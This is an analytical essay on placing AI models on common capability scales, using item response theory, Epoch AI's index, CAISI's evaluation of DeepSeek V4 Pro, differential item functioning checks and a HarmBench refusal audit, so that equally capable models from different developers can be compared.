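Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Applied to AI, it treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together.

CAISI uses the simplest version, which has one parameter for each task:

p = σ(θ − δ)

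Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and p is the chance that the model solves the task. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above. The odds of success are e to the power (θ − δ), so a model that is one unit more able than another has about 2.7 times the odds of success on every task.

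Nobody observes θ or δ directly. The evaluator estimates them in four steps:

1. Record which models solved which tasks.
2. Guess an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task, and use the formula to work out how likely each recorded result was.
3. Adjust the guesses until the recorded results are as likely as possible.
4. Choose a zero and a unit. Adding five to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the data can't settle where the scale starts.

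The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Suppose the tasks within each test are equally hard. Model A solves half of test X, model B solves half of test Y, and a third model solves 73% of X and 27% of Y. The third model's ability is one unit above X's difficulty and one unit below Y's, so Y is two units harder than X. A's ability equals X's difficulty and B's equals Y's, so B is two units more able than A, although both scored 50%.

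IRT doesn't remove the need to choose tests well. If the tests suit one developer, that developer's models will still come out too high. If every model attempts the same tasks, the one-parameter version ranks them in the same order as their share of correct answers, after any weighting. Fitting it also makes it possible to fill gaps in the results and to express the distance between models in odds.

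### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, is the best-known public scale of this kind. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and its items are whole benchmarks where CAISI's are single tasks. The formula in Epoch AI's methodology has an extra parameter:

expected score = σ(α[C − D])

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch illustrates the slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (D = 145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively.

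| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

For a model at 140, the WeirdML calculation is σ(0.08 × [140 − 145.4]) = σ(−0.43), or 39%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A rule such as "match models that score within five percentage points of each other" is therefore looser on WeirdML. Near the middle of the range, five percentage points correspond to about 2.5 ECI points on WeirdML and one on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark is better for checking a close match, but only among models near its difficulty, because models far above or below that level all score close to 100% or 0%.

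To fix the scale, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, after rescaling each benchmark to run from 0 to 1. A model that qualifies keeps its other scores too. The four-score minimum prevents Epoch from rating a model only on tests that are trivial or impossible for it, but it also leaves some models without an ECI to match on.

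Each score comes with a 90% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ECI is 149.2, with an interval from 147.5 to 151.2 in the data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026. That interval spans about three months of progress at the frontier, and at least nine US models from four developers have central scores inside it. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch fixes their positions and measures every other model relative to them. For a matched pair, the researcher needs the uncertainty of the difference between the two models' scores. Subtracting the published intervals gives only a rough estimate of this, since both scores come from the same fit and their errors may be correlated.

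The weakest point of the index is probably its data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) described the original version, which used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests under consistent conditions, while others came from outside sources that generally gave different models different supporting software. If evaluators tend to run a company's models on benchmarks that suit those models, the index will be biased too. Google DeepMind, whose models appear on the scale, funded the paper, although Epoch alone controls the index.

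Even so, the index predicts results that weren't used to build it. Ho and colleagues took about 60% of the models with known time horizons and fit a line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon. For the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variation. They acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities.

#### Order is safer than distance

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that scales like the ECI can roughly order models but can't measure how far apart they are. The distances depend on the choice of a logistic curve, and other curves may fit the benchmark scores just as well. Stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another changes the gaps between models but not their order.

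This is a serious objection to claims about how fast AI is improving. Matching is less affected, because equal scores stay equal however the scale is stretched. The problem is greater when a researcher keeps unequal models and adjusts for capability by regression. Fitting a straight line assumes that each extra point on the scale has the same effect on behaviour, so a different curve could change the estimate of the developer's effect. This is a reason to prefer close matches to statistical adjustment where there are enough models. Another option is to repeat the regression with each model's rank in place of its score.

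The objection also applies to the tolerance a researcher allows. Two models a point apart may be nearly equal in one part of the scale and less so in another, so "within two points" is a convention, and researchers should state it and test other values.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It tested the model on nine benchmarks covering cyber tasks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fitted the one-parameter formula above, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models for the comparison over time. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally.

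CAISI reports ability in points, like chess ratings, and says that a 200-point gap triples the odds of solving a task. Its later summary for GLM-5.2 gives the same scale as a tenfold increase in the odds per 400 points, which is about 3.16 times per 200. On that scale, a gap of g points multiplies the odds by 10^(g/400).

| Model | Score, with 95% interval | Odds of solving a task, relative to V4 Pro | Chance on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time |
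|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 ± 28 | 14 | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 3.1 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 0.75 | 43% |

On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 199 points below Opus 4.6, one of the two models it had seemed to equal on DeepSeek's benchmarks. That gap is about five times its margin of error.

The 51-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini is much less certain. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference is √(28² + 46²), or about 54 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from −3 to 105 points, and V4 Pro's odds of solving a task could be anywhere from about equal to GPT-5.4 mini's to 1.8 times as high. V4 Pro tied or beat GPT-5.4 mini on all eight tests for which CAISI reported both scores, so it is probably a little more able. But CAISI was reasonable to treat the two as similar when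 it compared their costs, and a matched panel could reasonably pair them too.

The interval doesn't cover every possible error. For example, CAISI may have picked the wrong domains, and no statistical margin from a single set of tests could account for that.

### Why the two sets of tests disagreed

CAISI's full results suggest that the disagreement came mostly from the tests each side used. It could have arisen without either side misreporting anything. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

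| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% | Not reported |
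| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |

#### Choice of domains

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five mathematics and science tests. Opus 4.6 won all four tests in other subjects, three of them by at least 14 percentage points. Someone who used only CAISI's mathematics and science results would have agreed with DeepSeek that the two models were about equal.

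The weights matter as well. Cyber and abstract reasoning each make up a fifth of CAISI's scale, with only one test each in this evaluation, and V4 Pro did badly on both. It did well on the three mathematics tests, but together they also make up a fifth. Equal weights are a sensible default, but a buyer who wants a mathematics tutor would give mathematics more weight.

A developer can also make its model look better, without any special training, by choosing which benchmarks to report. Suppose two models are equally able, and the difference between them on any one benchmark varies by luck with a standard deviation of four points. If a developer reports only the half of the benchmarks where its model does better, it will show an average lead of about three points. CAISI avoided this problem by committing to its overall suite before it could see which tests favoured which models.

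Moonshot's results for Kimi K3 may show the same effect. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, according to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* On the ECI the two models are almost level, at 157.3 and 157.7. If they were equally good at everything, Kimi K3 would be very unlikely to win 30 of 35 by chance. Either Moonshot's list favours things Kimi K3 is good at, or the ECI underrates it.

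#### Tuning to public tests

Developers can train their models on tasks similar to those in public benchmarks, which can raise scores by more than it raises general ability. The results of CAISI's two software tests seem at first to fit this explanation. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 percentage points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 16 on the private PortBench, where models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

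But GPT-5.4 mini showed the same pattern. It scored 32 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with drops of 30 points for V4 Pro, 19 for Opus 4.6 and 3 for GPT-5.5. PortBench may be a harder test that separates strong models from weaker ones that score similarly on an older benchmark. Or OpenAI's small model may be as heavily tuned as DeepSeek's large one. Either way, the drop isn't unique to DeepSeek, and it would be wrong to treat it as evidence about Chinese developers.

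#### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. One way to look for it is to compare a model's scores on an old exam and a new one. gleech did this with the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Models scored lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, although human scores rose slightly. Scores fell by an average of 21% for the seven Chinese models and 10% for the twelve Western ones.

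That difference is weak evidence (p = 0.09). A second group found falls of 19.4% and 15.6%, and a third found falls of 11.2% and 10.8%. gleech discounts both results because they included many poor models, and points out that a bigger fall doesn't prove contamination.

The comparison's two groups also weren't matched on capability, which is a problem because weaker models tended to lose more. DeepSeek's V3 (March 2025 version) started at 52% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 44%, and each lost 21% of its score. Among models that started above 80%, losses varied more. MiniMax-M1 lost 28% and DeepSeek's R1 lost 15%, while OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 each lost only 2%. Differences between individual developers look like a more plausible explanation than a national pattern.

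All of these models came out before V4 Pro, so we can't use their results to determine whether V4 Pro was trained on its test questions. CAISI's report doesn't establish contamination either. Contamination could explain a gap between public and private test scores, but so could harder private tests.

#### Tests that outsiders can't check

Private tests protect against both tuning and contamination, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks. They therefore can't judge whether PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself, is fair or happens to suit American models. CAISI is a US government body that compares US and Chinese products, so it has an obvious interest in the result. Private tests are also hard to keep private for long. Whoever hosts a closed model receives the questions when someone tests it, and CAISI notes that the ARC-AGI-2 tasks may have been exposed to a limited number of third parties.

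The best available check is another evaluator's scale, Epoch AI's ECI. V4 Pro scores 149.2 on it, close to GPT-5 (150) and GPT-5.4 mini (149.3) and well below Opus 4.6 (155.0) and GPT-5.4 (156.5). Epoch AI therefore finds the same nearest equals as CAISI, without using PortBench. The check isn't fully independent, because the two organisations share several public benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified. Still, CAISI's estimate of general ability looks better supported than DeepSeek's, and the choice of domains explains more of the disagreement than any proven misconduct does.

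### Who counts as equal now

New models have come out since May, and the estimates have changed. The table pairs recent Chinese models with US models that had nearly the same ECI on 1 September 2026, and gives 90% intervals in brackets.

| Chinese model | ECI | US model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 (155.6–159.8) |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | GPT-5.4 | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) |
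| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.2 (149.9–154.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April version | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) | GPT-5.4 mini | 149.3 (147.8–151.0) |

The leading US model in that data was Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, and no Chinese model was within five points of it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both came out later. DeepSeek's August update kept almost the same name but raised V4 Pro by six points, enough to bring it level with Opus 4.6. If a study says only that it tested "DeepSeek V4 Pro", readers can't tell whether the version it used was level with Opus 4.6.

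A model's published score can also change when the model hasn't. In an earlier dataset from Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.1. By September, Gemini had fallen to 154.6 and GPT-5.4 had risen to 156.5. GPT-5.4 had gone from half a point behind to about two points ahead, so researchers should record the date of the scores they use.

The scales disagree more about some models than others. For GLM-5.2, the disagreement is fairly small. In July, CAISI (2026) judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) found it closest to Opus 4.6 on short, narrow cyber tasks. Its gap to the closed frontier was somewhat longer on extended attacks against simulated networks, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. On the ECI, its nearest neighbour in the table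 is Claude Sonnet 4.6. The closest US model therefore depends on the measure, but all three are within about three ECI points of GLM-5.2, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

Kimi K3 is harder to place. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, which would make the two about equal. On the ECI, it is nearly four points behind GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Opus 4.8. Its cyber results are weaker. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 tasks in which models try to exploit flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The most capable models gained full control in an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading US models. The interval around its overall cyber score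 is unusually wide because that score uses only the 41 browser tasks, while the other models' scores use more tests. In a study of cyber misuse, matching Kimi K3 on the ECI would probably pair it with US models that are better at hacking.

Lags in months can mislead in a similar way. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and eight ECI points. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. The frontier moves in jumps that the long-run trend smooths out, so a lag in months doesn't convert reliably into a difference in ability. Matching on scores is safer.

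Researchers have to choose a capability scale, but they can choose it before looking at the behaviour results, as CAISI did with its benchmarks, and then repeat the comparison on a second scale. Suppose the April version of V4 Pro turned out to be easier to hijack than Opus 4.6 but no easier than GPT-5.4 mini. Matching models on DeepSeek's benchmarks would then appear to show a difference between developers at equal capability, while matching them on CAISI's scale would show none. A report that gave only one of these comparisons would hide how much the result depended on the scale.

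## Whether equal scores mean equal ability

Even on a scale that everyone accepts, two models with the same score can be good at different things. This matters when the behaviour under study depends on one of those things. For example, whether an agent obeys a planted instruction may depend on how well it keeps track of a long task, and hardly at all on how much chemistry it knows. If developer A's models get their scores mainly from agent tasks and developer B's mainly from science questions, matching by total score will pair models that differ in the ability that affects the behaviour.

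*Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data*, a paper on educational testing, describes two test-takers whose abilities in two subjects add up to the same total. One has an ability of −1 in the first subject and 1 in the second, and the other has the reverse. But on a question of difficulty zero in the first subject, the one-parameter formula that CAISI uses gives the first test-taker a 27% chance of answering correctly and the other a 73% chance.

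### How much one number leaves out

Among AI models, most abilities rise together. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Factor analysis, which looks for underlying traits that would explain why scores rise and fall together, gives a similar result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and found that one dimension accounted for 79% of the variation across twelve benchmarks. Both papers took their data from Artificial Analysis, so they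 are not independent confirmations.

These figures support matching less than they seem to. If one factor explains 75% of the differences among all models, any difference between two models with the same score on it must come from the other 25%, which is a mixture of noise and real differences in what the models are good at.

The wide range of models also inflates the agreement between benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, and one measure in its comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Researchers match models that are much closer in ability, which benchmarks are more likely to rank differently.

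### The Claude component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to examine what remains in benchmark scores after removing general capability. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, then the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

The largest component held about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. This is close to what Epoch AI's index measures. The next component was much smaller. These are the benchmarks that counted most towards it:

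| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

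A model scores high on this component if it is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than expected from its general capability. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o. So a researcher who matched Claude and OpenAI models on general capability to compare how they behave as agents would probably have compared Claude models with weaker agents.

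The evidence for this component is weak. The component was only about as large as the second component in random data of the same shape. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models, which could make models from one family look more alike than they are. All ten models are now old, and their successors may have different strengths. But the pattern fits what Anthropic was known to be working on at the time.

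### Whether general capability is deep or contingent

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in models' scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for all of that work.

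Benchmark results look much the same in both worlds, but matching is more reliable in the deep world. There, two models with the same true capability are about equally good at any task, including untested ones, so a researcher could match on any good set of benchmarks. In the contingent world, an equal total only means that two developers' efforts happened to add up to the same number. It is weak evidence of equal ability on anything the benchmarks left out. A model's strengths also reflect its developer's priorities in that world, so the abilities that the match misses will tend to differ by developer and confound the comparison.

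Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material may be stronger evidence, though they might spend that money even if training on one task helps with many others. A cleaner test would be to give models an unusual task that nobody trained them on and see whether general capability predicts the results. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

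My reading of the evidence would be simpler to state if developers' profiles were either fixed or random, but they seem to be neither.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) compares the top-rated model from each developer on the voting site Arena at successive dates from March 2024 to September 2026. It adjusts for each developer's overall strength and each category's overall difficulty to measure relative strengths across eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. In 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. For instance, Anthropic was always weaker in the English category than its overall rating would suggest, and Cohere was always stronger in creative writing.

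The other 75 combinations changed sign at least once. Developers also tend to repair their weaknesses. For every additional ten points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release gained about 4.8 more points there. The profiles grew more distinct at first but have recently become less so. Researchers therefore can't assume that a developer's known strengths carry over to its newest model, and have to measure them again. The profiles are based on users' votes, so they may partly reflect style.

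Specialised models are the clearest case of a misleading total score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) warns that a model trained mainly for coding will be better at coding than a general-purpose model with the same score on Epoch AI's index. A large gap in total scores can also come from one narrow skill. In *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for educational uses, two models can differ by about ten points in general capability almost entirely because of competition mathematics. InnoSpark-235B, a model specialised for education, scored 81% on a standard set of mathematics problems and 85% on a Chinese-language knowledge exam, but no more than 20% on any of three years of the AIME competition. Those low AIME scores would matter little in a study of how models treat pupils' essays.

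### Size and release date

A general factor can also reflect something simpler than ability, such as model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 19 sets of reasoning questions answered by 4,395 language models. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the sets shared. The statistical model did not include the language models' sizes, yet the number of parameters explained about 47% of the variation in this factor. After Kearns adjusted every score for size, the average correlation between question sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

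Kearns then added size to the statistical model as a cause of ability. Three substantial factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They corresponded roughly to simple counting and parsing, reasoning and understanding meaning, and keeping track of many steps. He concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size.

That conclusion seems too strong. Making a model larger is one way to make it more able, so a factor that tracks size may still measure ability, and with a correlation of 0.48 after the adjustment, the question sets still have much in common. The finding does matter for matching, because a factor estimated from models of very different sizes largely reflects those differences in size. It may be much less informative about two models of the same size whose developers trained them on different data.

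For leading models, whose sizes are mostly secret, release date plays a similar role. In Zhu's data it explained about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 75% to 60%. The interval around the drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the data are compatible with no drop. Zhu recommends comparing models from the same release window, but when one side trails, it is often impossible to match those models on capability too.

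Zhu also tested whether one number is enough, by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of economically useful work, a single average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, but it reversed with methods built on decision trees. A single index is evidently hard to beat for predicting a typical model's scores, but the few extra points that three factors explain matter more when comparing two models with the same index score.

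### Giving each model several scores

The natural response is to replace the single scale with several. An extension of Epoch AI's index has four scales, which cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent work, and older question-answering tests. A researcher studying agents could then match models on the agent score alone.

There isn't yet enough data to estimate separate abilities well. Only about 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a result, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Repeated runs of the same analysis produced different sets of abilities until the modellers assumed that human experts are at least as good as average people at every skill, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the one before.

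The assumption about releases is reasonable for forecasting but awkward for matching, because a model with few results then gets part of its score from its place in its developer's product line. No leading current model has been evaluated on the tests that define the question-answering scale, so a match on that scale would rest mostly on assumption.

### Checking single questions for differences between developers

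Another approach is to keep the single score and look for questions whose results it doesn't explain. If a test measures one ability, two groups with equal ability should pass any given question at the same rate. If they don't, the question shows differential item functioning (DIF). Test designers use DIF to find, for example, mathematics questions that are unfairly hard for pupils still learning English.

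A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if groups still differ on it after matching. A difference in averages alone does not establish DIF, because a less able group may do worse on every question.

The usual check is the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which Holland and Thayer applied to DIF in 1988, according to *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment*. For two developers, it works like this:

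1. Give every model a score on the whole test and sort the models into bands of similar score.
2. Take one question. In each band, count how many of each developer's models pass and fail it.
3. In each band, multiply A's passes by B's fails and divide by the number of models in the band. Add up the results.
4. Do the same with A's fails and B's passes.
5. Divide the total from step 3 by the total from step 4. The result is an odds ratio, which is 1 if equally able models do equally well whoever made them.
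6. Repeat for every question, and flag those whose ratio is further from 1 than chance would explain.

Here is an invented example with 12 models in each band:

| Band | A passes | A fails | B passes | B fails | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 × 5 / 12 = 0.83 | 4 × 1 / 12 = 0.33 |
| Middle | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 × 4 / 12 = 1.33 | 2 × 2 / 12 = 0.33 |
| High | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 × 2 / 12 = 0.83 | 1 × 4 / 12 = 0.33 |
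| Total | | | | | 3.0 | 1.0 |

At the same overall score, A's models have three times the odds of passing this question (an odds ratio of 3), so passing it must depend on something besides what the overall score measures.

### The HarmBench audit

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, ran this check on HarmBench, a set of requests that models ought to refuse. They used published results for 81 models on 398 requests, and counted an answer as a pass only if both of the models that graded it had given it full marks.

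The audit matched models on their tendency to refuse harmful requests, not on general capability, so it doesn't show whether equally capable models from different developers behave alike. It does show what can go wrong when researchers match models on a single score that mixes several things, and a capability index can have the same problem.

Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. The two groups had similar average pass rates, 87% and 89%. After matching models on the single refusal score, the researchers still found differences between the groups on 13 requests. To set the threshold for flagging a difference, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference, and recorded the largest gap on any request in each set. They flagged a request only if its gap exceeded the 95th percentile of those largest gaps. If there were no real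 differences, they would therefore flag one or more requests only about 5% of the time.

HarmBench contains 199 direct requests, 99 requests set inside a longer scenario and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers gave each model a separate refusal score for each type and matched models within each type, the number of flags fell from 13 to one. A second method, which uses exact scores instead of bands, gave 17 flags before this change and two after it.

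The three types of request probably measure different things. A statistical model with a separate ability for each type predicted results hidden from it better than any model with one ability. Scores on direct requests and scenario requests correlated at 0.79, but copyright scores correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether an AI model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with judging whether a request is harmful. Leaving out the copyright requests did not fully solve the problem, since a statistical model with two abilities still predicted the remaining results slightly better than a model with one.

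Mixing request types could produce the flags. Suppose A's models are better at refusing copyright requests and B's are better at refusing direct ones. A model from A and a model from B with equal total scores will then differ on both types, and many individual requests will show DIF. For the copyright requests, matching models by their copyright scores instead of their totals removes the DIF.

But matching on the copyright score also removes a real difference between the developers. In this example, A's models refuse copyright requests more often, perhaps because A trained them to. Matching pairs models that refuse these requests equally often, so the comparison can't detect that difference. The drop from 13 flags to one is what Stewart and colleagues would expect if the single score had mixed different behaviours together, but they caution that narrower matching can also remove real differences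 between developers, and their test can't distinguish the two explanations.

Other requests may also differ, even though only one was flagged. With a looser threshold, set for each request separately, the number of flags fell from 94 to 50, but chance alone would produce about 20. When the researchers matched within seven subject areas, two cybercrime requests still stood out. The groups are also very small for this method. *Beyond the Score*, which describes the same check in exams for emergency doctors, gives a recommended minimum of 200 people per group. Models from one developer also resemble each other, so 21 of them provide less information than 21 unrelated test-takers would.

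The audit's other comparison shows how DIF differs from an average gap. Closed models passed 78% of requests and open-weight models 51%, yet the audit flagged no requests using either the single score or the narrower ones. Open-weight models refused less across the whole set of requests, and the overall score captured this difference.

#### The same check across languages

A capability match can also fail when a study changes language. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 small models translated versions of two benchmarks and tested whether each question became easier or harder relative to the others. On average, the relative difficulty of 48% of the school mathematics questions and 32% of the MMLU exam questions differed significantly from English. Even in the least affected language, about a third of the mathematics questions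 and a fifth of the exam questions shifted.

Model rankings were more consistent across languages than individual questions were. When the researchers used one language to choose half the questions and ranked models on them, the ranking usually agreed closely with the ranking from the full test in another language, with correlations of about 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for MMLU. An English score is therefore a fair guide to which models are strong in Chinese, but a doubtful basis for calling two models equal in Chinese. A study that tests behaviour in Chinese should check that its models also have matching capabilities in Chinese.

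### How errors in the score spoil a match

If a scale measures the right ability but with some random error, groups matched on it will still differ in ability, in a predictable direction.

Suppose developer A's models average 160 and developer B's average 150, and a researcher picks a model from each that scored 155. A's model scored below its group's average. It may be weaker than A's other models, or chance may have lowered its score. B's model scored above its group's average, and chance may have raised its score. On average, then, A's model is better than its score indicates and B's is worse. *Lord’s Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* traces this argument to work by Campbell and Erlebacher more than forty years earlier, on comparisons of children with equal test scores.

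The size of the error depends on the scale's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores within a group that reflects real differences. With the usual assumption of normally distributed scores,

expected true score = group mean + reliability × (observed score − group mean)

With a reliability of 0.8:

- A's model: 160 + 0.8 × (155 − 160) = 156
- B's model: 150 + 0.8 × (155 − 150) = 154

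The two models have the same score, but A's is expected to be two points more capable. In general, the remaining gap equals the original gap times one minus the reliability, here 10 × 0.2 = 2. If behaviour changes with capability at a constant rate, matching leaves a fifth of the false difference the researcher hoped to remove. In the earlier hijacking example, where each point of capability lowered the rate by half a percentage point, B's model would look one percentage point worse for reasons unrelated to B's safety training.

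Reliability depends on the panel as well as the scale. Epoch AI's interval for the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro implies a standard error of about 1.1 points. That gives a reliability of about 0.95 if the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 5 points, but only about 0.8 if the group contains only similar flagship models, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Measurement error is therefore a bigger problem in a panel of closely similar models, though the gap between the groups may also be smaller there.

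The same error can create false DIF. DeMars (2010), in *Type I Error Inflation for Detecting DIF in the Presence of Impact*, explains that groups matched on observed scores may still differ in true ability, which can make a fair question appear to favour one group. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar averages on HarmBench, so this is unlikely to explain the 13 flags.

One remedy is to match models on their expected true scores. In the example, a model from A that scored 153.75 and a model from B that scored 156.25 both have an expected true score of 155. This works on average but can be unfair to a particular model. It treats B's best model as probably lucky, when B may have made a breakthrough. It also requires choosing a group, because a model can be above average for its country and below average for its developer. The correction is therefore more useful as a check on the main result than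 as a replacement.

Better measurement helps without requiring these assumptions. Averaging two equally good scales with independent errors would raise the reliability from 0.8 to 0.89 and cut the remaining gap from 2 points to 1.1. The gain is smaller when the scales share benchmarks, as Epoch AI's and CAISI's do. Averaging does not remove an error that always favours the same developer, such as one caused by contamination of its training data.

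### Choosing what to match on

Since no single score is right for every study, the researcher should start from the behaviour and ask which abilities a model needs to show it or avoid it. For hijacking, these probably include following long tasks and using tools. For repeating party narratives in Chinese, they include fluency in Chinese and knowledge of recent history. The *ADELE technical blog* describes rubrics for rating how much each task demands of 18 capabilities, which make this less of a guess. A researcher could rate the behaviour test and the capability benchmarks on the same rubrics, then match models on the benchmarks that make similar demands.

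The ability used to match models must be distinct from the behaviour being studied. For a hijacking study, a benchmark of long office tasks is suitable. Matching on a benchmark of spotting planted instructions would hide the effect of training against hijacking, and narrow matching may have caused the same problem in the HarmBench audit.

Matching on many abilities at once leaves few usable pairs. Suppose each of two groups has 12 models, giving 144 possible pairs, and a quarter of the pairs are close enough on any one ability. Then 36 pairs match on one ability, but if four abilities were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one pair to match on all four. Real abilities are correlated, so the loss is smaller, but a panel can usually support matching on only two or three well-chosen abilities.

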